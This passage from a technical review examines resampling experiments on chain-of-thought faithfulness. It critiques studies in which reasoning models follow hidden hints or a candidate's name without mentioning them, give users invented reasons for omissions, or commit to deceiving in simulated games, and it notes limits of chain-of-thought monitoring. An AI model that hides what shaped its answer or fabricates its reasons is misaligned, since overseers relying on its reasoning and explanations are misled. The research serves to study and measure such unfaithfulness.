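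A rule that requires stability errs in the other direction. Suppose the true hint effect is zero at the last ten cuts and both rates are 0.5. With 100 samples per prompt, each cut has nearly a one-in-five chance of showing an effect of 0.10 or more, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is above 80%. Any such cut delays the measured commitment point. The problem is smaller when the late rates are close to 0 or 1, as they often are, because sampling error is smaller there.

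The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 20 cuts and 100 samples, it raises the smallest hint effect that counts as significant from about 0.14 to about 0.21 when the rates are near 0.5. Holm's method, which Wang and Zhu apply to their main comparisons, is less strict. It holds the strongest result to the Bonferroni level and relaxes the level step by step for the others. An experimenter can also choose the most interesting cut from one set of continuations and then measure its effect with a fresh set, so that the search doesn't bias the estimate.

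### Why questions are the unit

A hundred continuations from one prefix give a precise rate for that prefix, but they say little about how hints affect other questions. Suppose an experimenter measures the hint effect on $m$ questions, using one trace for each. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true effects across questions and $s$ the sampling error within each one. The average effect then has a standard error of

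$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + s^2}{m}}.$$

With 40 questions, $\sigma = 0.20$ and 100 samples per prompt ($s \approx 0.07$), the standard error is 0.034. Treating all 4,000 continuations per condition as independent evidence would give 0.011, about a third of the correct value. Doubling the samples per question only reduces the error to 0.033, while doubling the number of questions reduces it to 0.024. Spreading the same 4,000 continuations over 400 questions, ten for each, would reduce it to 0.015.

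Real data cluster in this way. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a small model wrote eight fresh traces for each of 367 problems, and 3.4% of the traces had a correct answer early but ended on a wrong one. The number of such traces per problem varied 2.6 times as much as it would have if all problems had been equally likely to produce them, and ten problems accounted for 40% of them. Treating the traces as independent would give a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 4.1%, while the paper's interval, which allows for the clustering, is 2.4% to 4.5%. A common way to compute such an interval is to resample whole problems with replacement many times, keeping each problem's traces together, and measure how much the average varies.

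### What an experiment costs

With $K$ cut points spread evenly from the start to the end of a trace of $L$ tokens, the average continuation has about $L/2$ tokens left to write. Sampling $n$ continuations at each cut therefore takes about

$$K \cdot n \cdot \frac{L}{2}$$

generated tokens per arm, meaning per experimental condition. With 20 cuts, 100 samples and a trace of 5,000 tokens, that is 5 million tokens. The insertion design needs a second arm without the hint, which makes 10 million tokens per question, or 400 million for 40 questions. A third arm with a neutral sentence adds half as much again.

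The transplant design can use fewer tokens, because its baseline needs measuring only before the first sentence. That measurement takes $nL$, or 500,000 tokens, for a total of 5.5 million.

The formula assumes that a new continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Wang and Zhu found that continuations were 1.05 times as long as the replaced text at the 10% mark on mathematics problems, and up to 1.45 times as long at the halfway mark on graduate-level science questions. An inserted hint may lengthen them further if it makes the model start over.

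In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) resampled 100,000 traces from four open-weight models to find where each model became committed to deceiving someone, in simulated settings such as a card game and a used-car sale. This required generating 91.5 billion tokens, or about 915,000 per trace, and took roughly six weeks on 24 graphics processors.

Prefix caching can avoid some of the repeated work by storing the values the model computed for earlier tokens. In the example, the model then processes the 5,000-token trace about once, rather than reprocessing the prefix for each of the 100 continuations, which would add about 5 million tokens per arm. Both arms can share the stored prefix when the hint comes at the cut, but not when it is in the question.

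Caching doesn't reduce the number of generated tokens. The model still has to write each continuation one token at a time, using the stored values for the whole prefix at every step. Since writing a token usually costs more than reading one, most of the cost remains.

### Cheaper ways to sample

Much of a typical curve is flat, so measuring every sentence equally well is wasteful. An experimenter can start with a few widely spaced cuts and add more where the rate changes. Merrill and Srivastava repeatedly added a cut in the middle of the interval with the largest rise. They measured 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, although the average trace had 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model.

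They took 50 samples per prefix and counted a rise of more than 0.3 as a commitment. That is about three standard errors, so with 14 comparisons on a flat curve, noise would cross the threshold in at most about 2% of traces. But the search reuses its earlier estimates, so if chance makes one rate too high, the interval before it shows a large rise and each new cut narrows the search towards that estimate. Taking new samples at the final two cuts would catch this error.

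Their test of the sample size also makes small samples seem more accurate than they are, because they drew those samples from the same 100 continuations they used as the reference. Of the large jumps found with all 100, 50 samples recovered 94% to within a sentence, and ten recovered 74%. If the true rate is 0.5, the rate in a subset of 50 typically differs from the rate in all 100 by 0.05, but from the true rate by 0.07.

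Bisection takes even less computation. It tests the middle of the trace, discards one half and repeats, so about six tests are enough for 64 sentences. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* to find the first error in a solution. If any continuation from the midpoint reached the right answer, they looked for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. This works if the prefix goes from sound to unsound only once and every test gives the right result. Luo and colleagues state the second assumption, but it is a strong one, because if a prefix leads to the right answer 10% of the time, eight continuations will all miss it 43% of the time.

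The assumption of a single change is a bigger problem for hint experiments. Suppose the hint effect falls below the threshold at sentence 20, rises above it from sentence 40 to 45, and then stays low. Bisection tests sentence 32, finds a low effect and moves to the earlier half. It reports commitment at sentence 20, although a hint could still change the answer 20 sentences later. Such curves are possible because the probability of an answer can rise and fall many times within a trace. Many prefixes also have intermediate success rates even after more sampling. Bulut took four more samples wherever one to three of the first four attempts had succeeded, and 55 of these 148 cases still had three to five successes out of eight. Bisection is useful for finding a candidate commitment point, but the experimenter still has to test later cuts to confirm it.

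An experimenter can save samples by drawing continuations in batches of 20 and stopping once the hint effect is clearly above or below the threshold. The stopping rule must account for the repeated checks. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, produces a false positive about 14% of the time. Wang and Zhu's procedure for cutting reasoning short stops at the first cut where enough continuations agree, and uses a median of nine model calls out of a possible 73. Because it doesn't test the later cuts, it cannot show that the answer stayed the same.

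Pooling neighbouring cuts can also reduce the number of samples needed. Bigelow and colleagues fit a statistical model that finds sharp changes and averages the counts between them. For a reasoning model resampled at each sentence, this made 30 samples about as accurate as 93 raw ones, but it improved accuracy almost not at all with 100 samples. Where the rate changed most sharply, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw data. On the two questions used to develop the method, its 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48–64% of the time. In their token-level data, widening the gap between cuts from 4 tokens to 16 more than doubled the error near sharp changes, and at 16 tokens the measurements mostly missed the change.

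Macar and colleagues call computing cost the main limitation of resampling, and they also tried spreading the samples over many traces. In a study of how a model judges résumés, they generated 500 traces for each résumé and version of the candidate's name, and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and estimated each group's average effect. With hints, this scheme would give a good average curve for a question but no commitment point for any single trace. The average could fall gradually even if each trace changed abruptly, because the changes could happen at different places.

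Limiting the length of continuations is a riskier way to save computation. Bulut first allowed 1,024 tokens of further reasoning, and one model seemed to have breakthroughs partway through its traces. With a limit of 4,096, the model could solve the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. The apparent breakthroughs were the points at which the rest of the solution began to fit within the limit. Bulut then compared each prefix with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model showed a large advantage from the prefix that a moderately longer fresh attempt could not match. A tight limit could distort a hint curve in the same way, because continuations from early cuts would more often run out of tokens before reaching any answer.

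### Errors in reading the answers

More samples reduce random error, but they do not correct errors made by a program that misreads the answers. If the program takes the first option letter in the final response, then "The professor's choice of B is wrong, so the answer is A" is recorded as B and counted as following the hint. Unhinted responses rarely contain such a sentence, so the results would show a hint effect even if no answer had changed.

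Small coding errors can have the same result. Wang and Zhu's program for reading forced answers removed a closing bracket and then a full stop, so an answer ending in a bracket and then a full stop kept its bracket and failed to match. Correcting this changed 90 gradings. The error affected only the forced answers, so it would have distorted the comparison with free continuations.

If misreadings are equally common in both arms and unrelated to the answer, they mostly make the effect harder to detect. If they depend on the hint or on the position of the cut, they can create an effect or hide one. Experimenters can check for this by reading a random sample of responses from each arm, at early and late cuts, without knowing which arm each came from. They can also count unreadable answers as a separate outcome, as Bigelow and colleagues do. In one of their examples, the curve changed sharply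 at the point where continuations stopped giving a recognizable answer.

### Which models researchers can use

The method requires the raw reasoning trace and permission to continue from an edited version. Models with downloadable weights provide both, because whoever runs the model controls its entire input. These models include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. Some hosting companies also let customers continue a partial trace on open-weight models.

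Many leading closed models return only a summary of their reasoning, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Google's recent Gemini models. A summary cannot replace the trace, because the model did not produce its answer by continuing from the summary. Even when a service returns the full trace, it may not accept an edited one as the start of a new response, as this method requires. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot run these experiments on closed models, although the companies that own the models can.

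Published results therefore come from open-weight models, and small ones are more practical because they take less compute to resample. Merrill and Srivastava used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, Bigelow and colleagues used 8 billion, and Bulut used even smaller models. Larger models are feasible when the number of traces is small. Macar and colleagues resampled 20 traces from each of four models, two of which had 235 billion and 253 billion parameters.

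Pasting a partial trace into an ordinary message and asking a closed model to continue it does not really get around the restriction, because the model receives the trace as user input and may process it differently from reasoning it has just generated.

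## Experiments that continue a hinted trace without the hint

Macar and colleagues ran the best-known transplant experiment in *Thought Branches*, which they posted in October 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They wanted to know where an unmentioned hint influences the trace, and whether it produces reasoning so poor that the same model, without the hint, would immediately reject it.

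### The original experiment

Macar and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The hints were the professor hints of Chua and Evans and always pointed to a wrong option.

The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. Macar and colleagues kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. They cut this trace after every sentence, placed each partial trace after the question without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times.

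Continuations ended in the hinted answer more often as the prefix got longer. The rate usually climbed gradually, without a sharp jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call the hint's effect diffuse and cumulative. They also call it subtle, because the unhinted model carries on from the biased text without immediately backtracking.

Paul B, Macar and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with hypothetical figures in *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post that preceded the paper. The model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time with none of the hinted trace in place, and 30% of the time after the first eight of 30 sentences. In a later replication that used the released data, the measured rate across 28 of the questions averaged 0.303 before the first sentence and 0.993 after the last.

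Macar and colleagues described the result more strongly over time. They call the rise "usually" gradual in the paper, contrast smooth influences with "single-step pivots" in the conference abstract, and report "no single pivot point" in the slides. The paper's wording fits the evidence better. With 100 continuations per cut, the change from one sentence to the next has a margin of error of up to ±0.14, so the data can rule out a large jump in a trace but cannot show that all its sentences matter equally.

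### Nudged reasoning

Macar and colleagues call this pattern nudged reasoning. In their account, the hint slightly shifts many of the choices a model makes as it writes, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to go back and check. The forum post gives the hypothetical example of a sentence favouring the hinted answer whose probability rises from 5% to 10%.

Small shifts in individual choices can add up to a large shift in the answer. Suppose a trace contains 21 independent choices, each favouring either A or B, and the majority decides the answer. If a hint raises the chance of favouring B from 50% to 60% at each choice, the chance that the model answers B rises from 50% to about 83%. Such a trace need not look odd, because the model might have written each sentence without the hint.

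Word frequencies also support this account. Across all the traces Macar and colleagues collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often under a hint. The paper doesn't specify whether this figure is a count per trace. If it is, shorter traces could produce the same drop. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports that words such as "alternatively" and "maybe" also became rarer, and that a classifier using only word frequencies could tell hinted from unhinted traces with 65–75% accuracy.

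The missing "Waits" suggest a simpler explanation. The model may make questionable statements at random and normally correct them, but under a hint stop correcting the ones that favour the hinted answer. The post's tests showed that hints do affect error correction, but gave no evidence that this explains the whole effect. The post also compared the probabilities of the same text with and without the hint. The sentences that most raised the hinted-answer rate tended to be the ones whose probability the hint had changed most. Both results appear only in footnotes, without figures.

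The post also suggests why the hint goes unmentioned. Models write down intermediate results and recalled facts because later steps can use them, but repeating a professor's opinion rarely helps with the next step. If so, a model may leave the hint out without trying to conceal it. The flaws in the resulting traces are hard to spot. In informal tests, stronger models often accepted the flawed reasoning, though they could easily answer the question themselves.

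### A replication in smaller models

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* (2026) is one researcher's write-up of a replication in two smaller models. One of them has 1.5 billion parameters and also learned from DeepSeek-R1, while the other, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained differently. Both continued the 14-billion-parameter model's traces without the hint, again with 100 continuations per cut.

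As a control, the researcher transplanted traces that the larger model wrote without a hint and that ended in the correct answer, sampling 25 continuations at each cut. For these traces, the rate is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

| Model continuing the trace | Transplanted traces | Rate before the first sentence | Rate after the last sentence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
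| Original 14B model | Hinted, wrong answer | 0.303 | 0.993 | 0.69 |
| 1.5B, same lineage | Hinted, wrong answer | 0.287 | 0.925 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted, wrong answer | 0.306 | 0.771 | 0.47 |
| 1.5B, same lineage | Unhinted, correct answer | 0.334 | 0.907 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unhinted, correct answer | 0.364 | 0.841 | 0.48 |

The hinted traces shifted the answers of both small models, so the traces' persuasive content is in the words, not in a private code that only the original model can read. But the correct traces shifted the answers about as much. The small models seem to accept the conclusion of the reasoning they are given, whether or not a hint shaped it.

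Of 35 questions that could be compared, Qwen3-1.7B followed both the hinted and the correct trace on 18. On seven others, it followed the correct trace 98% of the time and the hinted one 15% of the time. On another six, it followed the hinted trace 97% of the time and the correct one 23% of the time. The researcher concludes that the model resists a trace because of its prior answer, not because it can detect biased reasoning.

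The baseline rates support this, although "prior answer" suggests a stronger preference than the model had, since in the second group it gave the hinted answer only 34% of the time unaided. In both groups, the model resisted an answer it almost never gave unaided (1% of the time in the first group and 5% in the second). The resistance was only partial. A rise from 1% to 15% multiplies the odds more than tenfold, so the text had considerable influence even where the final rate stayed low.

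The replication also found that the original paper's released data had 47 entries but only 38 different questions, because some questions were repeated with identical traces. The paper reports 40 questions, which matches neither number. The repeats give some questions extra weight and make the results look slightly more precise than they are, but they could hardly have caused a rise of this size.

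The replication also has weaknesses. Its answer-reading program recognized only letters in parentheses and missed about 6% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, including more than half on three questions. In a small sample from those three questions, answers in the missed format were correct less often, so the control rate for Qwen3-1.7B may be somewhat too high. Macar and colleagues had also selected the questions because the larger model was easy to sway on them, and the same may be true of a model of the same lineage.

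### How much of the rise comes from choosing the traces?

Every trace in the original experiment ended in the hinted answer. Traces chosen by their final answer drift towards that answer on average even without a hint, as the invented example with a baseline of 0.20 showed. The result of the control with correct traces looks very much like this drift.

The drift starts from a baseline that averages about 0.30, and its size depends on how often the model gives the hinted answer when the hint is present. A complete trace nearly always leads back to its own answer, so if Macar and colleagues had picked hinted traces at random, the final transplant rate would have been close to the rate at which the model follows the hint. They picked only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the final rate had to be close to 1.

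| Rate of the hinted answer with the hint present | Rise for traces picked at random | Additional rise from picking by the ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Macar and colleagues state only that the hint raised the rate by more than 0.10 on each question. At that minimum, six-sevenths of the rise would come from the choice of traces, compared with only one-seventh if the hint raised the rate to 0.90.

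The same uncertainty applies to the individual traces. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, calculate the smallest share of answers for which an influence must be responsible. If the rate of an answer is $f$ with the influence and $b$ without it, that share is

$$\frac{f - b}{f}.$$

If the hint raises the rate of the hinted answer on a question from 0.30 to 0.40, it accounts for 25% of the hinted answers. The model might have reached the other 75% anyway. The hint may therefore have played no part in a trace picked by hand from this group, in which case the model would have no use of the hint to disclose.

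Rerunning the model without the hint would not identify which traces the hint affected. Bürger and colleagues point out that removing even an irrelevant sentence can change which token the model samples, and the rest of the trace may then differ. The answer could therefore change by chance. This kind of experiment can measure the hint's influence on the distribution of answers, but it cannot attribute any single answer to the hint.

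Some of the 40 questions may also not belong in the set, because with 100 answers per condition, a hint that has no effect still passes a 10-point test up to about 9% of the time. Bürger and colleagues use 1,000 traces per condition to select their cases and another 1,000 to measure the effect, so that chance results in the first sample do not bias the estimate.

Both remedies described earlier would work here. Transplanting hinted traces picked at random would show how much the hint contributes and where in the trace its influence builds up.

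The other remedy is to compare the hinted traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer. With a baseline of 0.30, about 30 of the 100 unhinted runs per question already reach that answer, so the experimenters would not need to generate more. If the two curves matched, nudging could still be true, since it predicts that hinted traces are ordinary traces made more common, but the hinted curve would no longer be evidence for it.

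The control in the replication comes close to this comparison, but its traces ended in the correct answer, and sound arguments may persuade a model sooner than unsound ones. The small models were also continuing another model's text. The control shows that a rise of this size can occur without a hint, but not how much of the original rise the hint caused.

The evidence from word choice is less exposed to this problem, because the drop in "Wait" comes from all the collected traces, not only those that ended in the hinted answer. The comparison of probabilities is better still, because it measures how much more likely the hint makes a fixed piece of text. That comparison would be stronger evidence for nudging than the transplant curve if it were published in full, with figures for each sentence.

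### Nudging or rationalisation?

Even if the hint caused the whole rise, how it did so would still be disputed. On the rival account, rationalisation, the model settles on the hinted answer first and then writes reasons for it. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit this account, since the hint encourages reasons for the hinted answer, but they still consider the trace a genuine, if biased, process of reasoning. They add that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which suggests that models don't simply adopt them.

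That last argument is weak because the failures are mostly on other questions, and the experiment uses only questions where the hint often worked. A model could ignore the professor when it knows the answer and adopt the professor's choice outright when it doesn't.

The gradual curve doesn't settle the dispute either, because the run that continues the trace never sees the hint. Suppose the model chose the Hohokam in the original run before writing anything, then argued for them over 20 sentences. The unhinted run would see little of that argument after three sentences and most of it after 15, so its answers would shift gradually even though the original choice came at the start. A transplant measures how far the text leads another run towards an answer, which the model may have settled on much earlier in the original run.

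Leaving the hint in place while resampling would be more informative. If nearly every continuation ends in the hinted answer from the first sentence on, the model may well be rationalising. If only half do, and the rate then rises in some traces and falls in others, the answer depends on what the model writes. Macar and colleagues already have the starting rate for every question, from their 100 hinted answers. A starting rate of 0.50 would mean that the hint alone had not fixed the answer before the reasoning began. Even then, the model might commit to an answer in its first sentence or two and rationalise from there, so the rate is also needed at later points. Experiments with forced answers often find abrupt changes.

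Bürger and colleagues address the dispute by testing whether the model could have given the answer without reasoning. They force an immediate answer with the influence present, and if the target answer has a probability below 1%, they conclude that the model cannot have been rationalising an answer it already had. In their main example, Qwen3-8B diagnoses thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that passed this test, and the traces almost never described it as a reason.

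They also checked whether this influence could have bypassed the reasoning. They took traces written without the fact about the patient's sex, found the point at which the forced answer stopped changing, and supplied the fact there without letting it alter the trace's stored activations. The effect on the answer was about 7% of the total effect, and about 14% for another field in the patient's record. These effects may be small partly because an answer that has just stopped changing is hard to move by any means. Still, the result is consistent with an influence that works mainly by shaping the reasoning, as nudging requires.

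The evidence is less clear for professor hints. When Bürger and colleagues ran hinted multiple-choice questions on Qwen3-8B, too few cases passed the test to give a result, because the model could usually produce the hinted answer without reasoning. The model may therefore have been rationalising, although being able to give an answer immediately doesn't mean it had already chosen that answer. Some hinted questions did pass with two smaller models, and those models still mentioned the hint in their traces less often than they should have. So rationalisation cannot explain every unmentioned hint, even on this kind of question.

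The main evidence on the other side comes from *Catching rationalization in the act*, by Mirtaheri and Belkin. Their probes, applied before the first token of reasoning, predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as a small language model that read the complete trace. This doesn't show that the model had already adopted the hinted answer, because a probe could succeed by detecting that the model is unsure about the question, and an unsure model is easier to sway by either route.

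The right explanation may depend on the type of hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata containing the answer encourages rationalisation because the model can copy the answer, while a subtler visual marking influences the answer through the reasoning. A professor's opinion lies somewhere between the two, because it gives an answer that the model still has to weigh.

A reader's comment under *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* objects more generally that perhaps much of a trace has no function, since earlier research by Anthropic had found that cutting a trace short often leaves the answer unchanged. The authors replied that checking a hunch can be useful even if it changes the answer in only, say, 1–10% of similar problems. They conceded that on trivial questions a long trace may be little more than a habit from training. Nudging requires questions on which the reasoning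 can still change the answer, and Macar and colleagues selected for those.

### A candidate's name as the hint

A second study in *Thought Branches* uses a job applicant's name as the hidden influence. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, using prompts compiled by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks. They kept the résumé the same and changed only the name, which was stereotypically Black or White and female or male. Models almost never cite the name as a reason for their decision.

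The study needed cases in which the decision could go either way, so Macar and colleagues chose eight résumés for which the model said yes 46% of the time on average. They used the sparse sampling described earlier, with one continuation per sentence across many traces, and replaced names and pronouns with neutral words before grouping the sentences by meaning. If $G$ is such a group and $s_i$ the sentence at position $i$, the effect of the group is

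$$\text{Effect}(G) = E_{s_i \in G}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid Q, C_{1:i}) - P(\text{yes} \mid Q, C_{1:i-1})\right],$$

the average change in the probability of an interview once the model has written a sentence of that kind. Macar and colleagues did not choose these traces by their outcome, so the selection problem of the hint experiment doesn't arise.

Most effects were small. Stating in the trace that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the probability of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. Stating that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. Remarks about overqualification had mixed effects in Macar and colleagues' tables, although the paper reports that they count against a candidate. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the probability by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3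 points for four others.

They then compared the traces for Black women with those for White men. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common in the traces for Black women, with a correlation of 0.25 between a sentence group's effect and the difference in its frequency. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it is in the same direction as the bias that Karvonen and Marks had found in the decisions.

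Macar and colleagues fitted a regression for each résumé to estimate how much of the name's effect passes through the reasoning. It predicted the decision in each original trace from the name and whether the trace contained a sentence from each of 16 groups. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

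This estimate is correlational, because it uses no resampling. The experimenters assigned the names, but the model generated the sentences, and whatever led it to write a sentence may also have led it to the decision. In an example from Macar and colleagues, traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a rejection 99% of the time, yet the sentence has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already determined the outcome. A regression can overstate such a sentence's influence. The 77.5% therefore measures how well the content of the traces accounts for the difference between the names, and the share that the text causes could be much lower.

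A transplant could measure that share directly. The experimenters would continue randomly chosen traces written for one name under the other name and see how much of the difference in interview rates persisted. They would first have to neutralise every name and pronoun in the traces, since a single "she" would preserve the original hint.

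## Experiments that write the hint into the trace

Unlike a transplant, an insertion tests whether a new hint can still change the answer at a given point. Experimenters have inserted false answers, instructions, corrections and distractions, and many of these changed the model's behaviour considerably. These results are hard to interpret as evidence about commitment, because a model can also respond by ignoring the insertion, stopping early or repeating itself.

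### A hint at the start

Yijie Hao, Lingjie Chen and colleagues posted *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* in March 2026 and presented it at the language-processing conference ACL in July. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose them so that one item (here Einstein) appeared in nearly every answer. They then started the model's reasoning with a decision to leave that item out. In the "plausible" hint, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and in the "extreme" hint, it was that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. The model continued reasoning from there and wrote its list.

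Each model answered each request 100 times per condition. The table gives the share of answers that included the expected item.

| Model | No hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Inclusion fell by 56 to 93 percentage points. These drops are the hint effects, since following the hint here means omitting the item. The paper's text gives a range of 73 to 92 points, which fits only the extreme hints. In a smaller test with ten requests, the plausible hint lowered inclusion by 63 points in lists of five and by 48 points in lists of eight, where an unwanted item has more places to reappear.

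Effects this large are less surprising given that the hint is a command, not just evidence like a professor's opinion. The requests also have no correct answer, so nothing the model works out later can contradict the hint.

The experiment cannot locate a commitment point, because the hint comes before the model has done any real reasoning. It measures the hint's effect only at the first point on the curve, like the row for zero sentences in the invented temple-mound example. The effect might vanish as soon as the model drafts its list, or it might last until the final sentence. In two sample traces, the hint follows a short opening that already names Einstein as a candidate, and the model still drops him. Finding the commitment point would require also inserting the same hint later, for instance after the model has drafted and defended its list.

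### What the model says about the hint

Hao and colleagues also tried one hint in three places. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents, with an instruction to avoid Lincoln. The model left Lincoln out each time, but explained the omission differently:

- With the hint in the user's message, the model treated it as the user's request and said so when asked.
- With the hint in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, its reasoning described the hint as a note belonging to "the assistant". It then gave the user an invented historical reason.
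- With the hint in the trace, it continued in the first person, as if the decision were its own, and again invented a reason for the user.

This result comes from one question and one model, so it gives no rates, and all three placements are at or near the start. It suggests that the two versions of the insertion design can work differently.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked each model why the item was missing, and another model judged whether the reply admitted the hint's influence. The three models admitted it in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies under extreme hints, compared with 14.2% to 70.9% under plausible hints. The rates stayed about as low when the researchers replaced the hatred in the extreme hint with a wish to deceive people, so training against hate speech is probably not the main reason for the low rates.

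As a control, Hao and colleagues inserted factual reasons for leaving out items that did not belong, such as Newton in a list of 20th-century scientists. The models gave the inserted reason in over 95% of replies. This shows the judge can recognise an admission, but a model could explain Newton's absence from his dates without using its trace.

The paper is also inconsistent about which replies it counts. In its method section, the researchers ask the question only when the model has omitted the item, but the results cover all 30,000 hinted answers. If they did ask every time, they often asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain leaving out an item it had included. Its admission rate among real omissions under plausible hints could then be as high as 63%, instead of the reported 35%. For extreme hints, the same correction would raise the rate only from 5% to 7%.

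The hint's role is much clearer here than in the professor experiments, whatever the exact rates. The models almost never omitted the item without a hint, so by the formula from Bürger and colleagues, the hint accounts for at least 99% of the omissions.

### A false answer at different depths

*[Postmortem] CoT Edit Resistance Experiments* (2026), a blog post, did vary the depth of the insertion. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model worked on 196 mathematics problems. The author inserted a fake final answer partway through the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Some runs used an absurd wrong answer and others the correct one.

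In 98% of runs the model then wrote something like "wait" or "actually", which the author takes as a sign that it had noticed a problem. This happened at every insertion depth. The model corrected the answer much less often, in 31% of runs when the insertion came 10% of the way through the trace and in 51% when it came at 70%. In the remaining runs it never accepted the false answer, but found the right one, returned to the inserted text, and alternated between the two until it ran out of tokens.

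The 98% figure needs a baseline, because reasoning models often write "wait" without any insertion. The rise from 31% to 51% is probably not chance, since it amounts to about four standard errors if the author ran every problem at both depths. It fits the idea that an answer becomes harder to dislodge as reasoning accumulates. But like Bulut's apparent breakthroughs, it could also come from the token limit, because a later prefix leaves less to write. Unhinted continuations from the same prefixes, with the same limit, would help separate these explanations, but the write-up doesn't describe any.

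The write-up also uses "commitment" in a different sense. The author cut traces at various depths, forced an answer, and applied the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In 84% of runs, the answer first appeared clearly at layer 26, the second to last. Predictions from earlier layers were mostly noise, although layer 25 sometimes predicted the word "nine" before the digit 9 appeared. When the layer 26 prediction had a probability above 0.5, the forced answer was correct 94% of the time.

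This locates the answer within the computation of a single token, but doesn't show when in the trace the model settled on it. Any token the model is about to output must be readable from the last layer, so finding it one layer earlier is weak evidence about the preceding reasoning.

### Three ways of not following a hint

The model failed to correct its answer in 69% of the runs at 10% depth, yet the definitions used so far would show no effect from the false answer. The model never adopted that answer, so the hint-following rate was zero at every depth, and the rule for the commitment point would place commitment at the earliest cut.

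The category "did not follow the hint" combines keeping the original answer, switching to a third answer, and giving no answer, which can hide large differences between results. In this invented example, the first column gives the outcomes from one cut without a hint, and the other columns give three possible results of adding a hint.

| Outcome | No hint | Hint, answer kept | Hint, answer abandoned | Hint, model loops |
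|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hinted answer | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Another answer | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| No answer | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The hint effect is zero in all three cases, but the model gives its original answer only in the first. In the second, the professor's support for B may have made the model doubt A and choose C. The third is ambiguous because a looping model might still return to A if it had more tokens. Rerunning the unfinished continuations with a higher token limit would show whether it does.

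An experimenter can capture all of this by computing the effect on each outcome $o$:

$$e_k(o) = P(o \mid Q, C_{1:k}, \text{hint at the cut}) - P(o \mid Q, C_{1:k}).$$

These effects add up to zero, since any outcome that becomes more common must displace others. Half the sum of their absolute values,

$$D_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o |e_k(o)|,$$

is the smallest share of continuations whose outcome must have changed. It is 0 in the first case and 0.46 in the other two. Requiring $D_k$ to stay low would be a stricter test of commitment than requiring a low hint effect. With few samples, though, $D_k$ comes out too high, because chance differences in either direction add to it.

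A loop can start without a hinted answer. In another experiment from the blog post, the author inserted only an expression of doubt, such as "Hmm", just before the model answered an easy question. This never produced a wrong answer, but it sometimes started a loop, even on 6 × 9. Inserting the neutral control sentence instead would show how many loops the interruption alone causes.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* reports a more complete set of outcomes, and they are very different. When the model was allowed to keep reasoning after the inserted wrong number described earlier, 93.6% of continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.4% from the same 90 points without the insertion. The inserted number was the final answer in 5.0% of these continuations, compared with 64.4% of forced answers.

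Several differences could explain why this model recovered so much more often than the one in the blog post. It already had a correct answer at every tested point, and the insertion read like its own correction. The wrong number was also believable because it was either an answer the model had given on another attempt at the same problem or a number that differed from the correct answer by one. The experiment tested only one depth per trace, so it cannot show whether recovery becomes easier or harder as reasoning continues.

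### When the model ignores the insertion

A model may also fail to follow a hint because it never uses it in its reasoning. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* while creating training data from 2,500 competition problems. When a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model failed on a problem, another model with access to a reference solution cut the trace back to its last useful step and inserted a hint. The hints ranged from naming the next goal to working out the step where the model was stuck.

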